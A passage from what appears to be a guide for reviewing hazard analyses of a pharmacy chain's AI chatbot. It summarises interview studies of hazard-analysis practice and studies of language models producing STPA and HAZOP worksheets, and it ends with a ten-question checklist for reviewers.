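People who build products with machine learning seldom use FMEA or STPA, according to Hong and colleagues. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) gives some of the reasons, based on interviews with eight people, including engineers, consultants and a university instructor. Martelaro and colleagues had approached 37 people and expected more to agree. They suspect the subject is sensitive because a company that knows about a risk may be liable for it.

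Only one of the eight interviewees described a formal process that their company tracked. They said that teams outside regulated industries had little incentive to do the work, and that existing methods were too slow for how software companies develop products. One had tried a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, which made it hard to trace a hazard as the system changed.

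Some problems concerned who took part. A designer on one team was usually left out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". At another company, employees who reported a possible failure received a bonus if it later happened. This encourages people to report risks, but they get nothing if the company prevents the failure.

The sample is small, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. They still suggest that a reviewer should ask for more than the hazard list, starting with the date of each session and the names and jobs of the people who attended. If every session took place in the week before launch, the team probably had little chance to change the design.

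### Language models as analysts

Language models can fill in hazard tables in minutes, so a long file is now weaker evidence of effort. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early experiment in which the January 2023 version of ChatGPT was given 78 STPA questions about a simple water heater. One question was whether switching the heater on too early could make the water dangerously hot.

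The two researchers graded the answers word by word. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something wrong in 59%. As they made the heater more complicated, the share of wrong words rose from 11% to 36%. Checking a wrong explanation sometimes gave them a useful idea, a benefit their scores don't measure.

A later study of an industrial plant shows how convincing a poor analysis can look. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a diagram of pipes and instruments to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini. Each model filled in complete HAZOP worksheets, which scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts. Yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. Gemini wrote the most, with about 34 scenarios per worksheet. Even at 37%, only about 13 of those would be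 valid, and an expert would have to separate them from the other 21.

LLAMA produced a worksheet for about one cent, but most of the safeguards the models generated were procedural. In the pharmacy, that would mean a file of reminders to check a drug's strength, but no software that rejects the wrong strength.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without human help. They also tried the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave the more comprehensive answers, but neither model analysed the system as a whole or followed up on its earlier answers. This is a serious weakness when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

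*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used more elaborate prompts to analyse a portable system for producing drinking water. Experts judged the results separately for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The pharmacy's reviewer could also judge the three separately, because a model may do well on one and badly on another.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, compares five models on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, about four times GPT-4o's average of 45, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 in between. The longer analyses could be more thorough or just more repetitive. The counts alone don't show which, and no practising safety engineers have scored the analyses.

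The researchers also had their tool analyse itself, and searched the results for key phrases related to eight principles for governing such tools, such as logging every use of the model. When they gave the tool a 66-word description of itself, the phrases matched four principles. When they gave it a 490-word description of the same components, the phrases matched all eight, so part of the apparent improvement in coverage came from the longer text alone. An early run had also suggested that fuller instructions to the model improved coverage, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings.

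Better models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched all eight principles, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together matched three. The length of the analyses may explain some of this difference, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about five times as many unsafe control actions as GPT-4o when each analysed the tool. Still, most of the models in these studies are well behind current ones, which may produce far more valid scenarios than the 2026 HAZOP study found.

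None of these accuracy rates comes from a chatbot that serves customers. The HAZOP figures are for an industrial plant and the 2023 figures are for a water heater. The study of the trail-recommendation chatbot illustrated a method but did not measure its accuracy. The pharmacy chain can estimate its own rate by having a pharmacist and an engineer grade 40 randomly chosen entries from a model's list before anyone reads the rest. If they accept only ten, the chain will need a better prompt, a better model or a lot of reviewing time.

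### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should ask for evidence with each answer.

1. What did the team leave outside the analysis, and who agreed to that?
2. Who took part, and did they include someone who deals with customers and someone who knows about security?
3. Does the list cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse of functions that work as designed, and harm to people who never use the chatbot?
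4. For five entries chosen at random, can an engineer explain how the harm would happen and show the test for it?
5. How many planted flaws did the team find, and what did it miss?
6. What did a second team find without seeing the first team's list?
7. Which known incidents could happen here but are missing from the file?
8. What did the developer change in the design because of the analysis, apart from warnings and training?
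9. If a language model suggested entries, which model was it, and what proportion did people reject?
10. What has changed in the chatbot, its model or its users since the date on the file?
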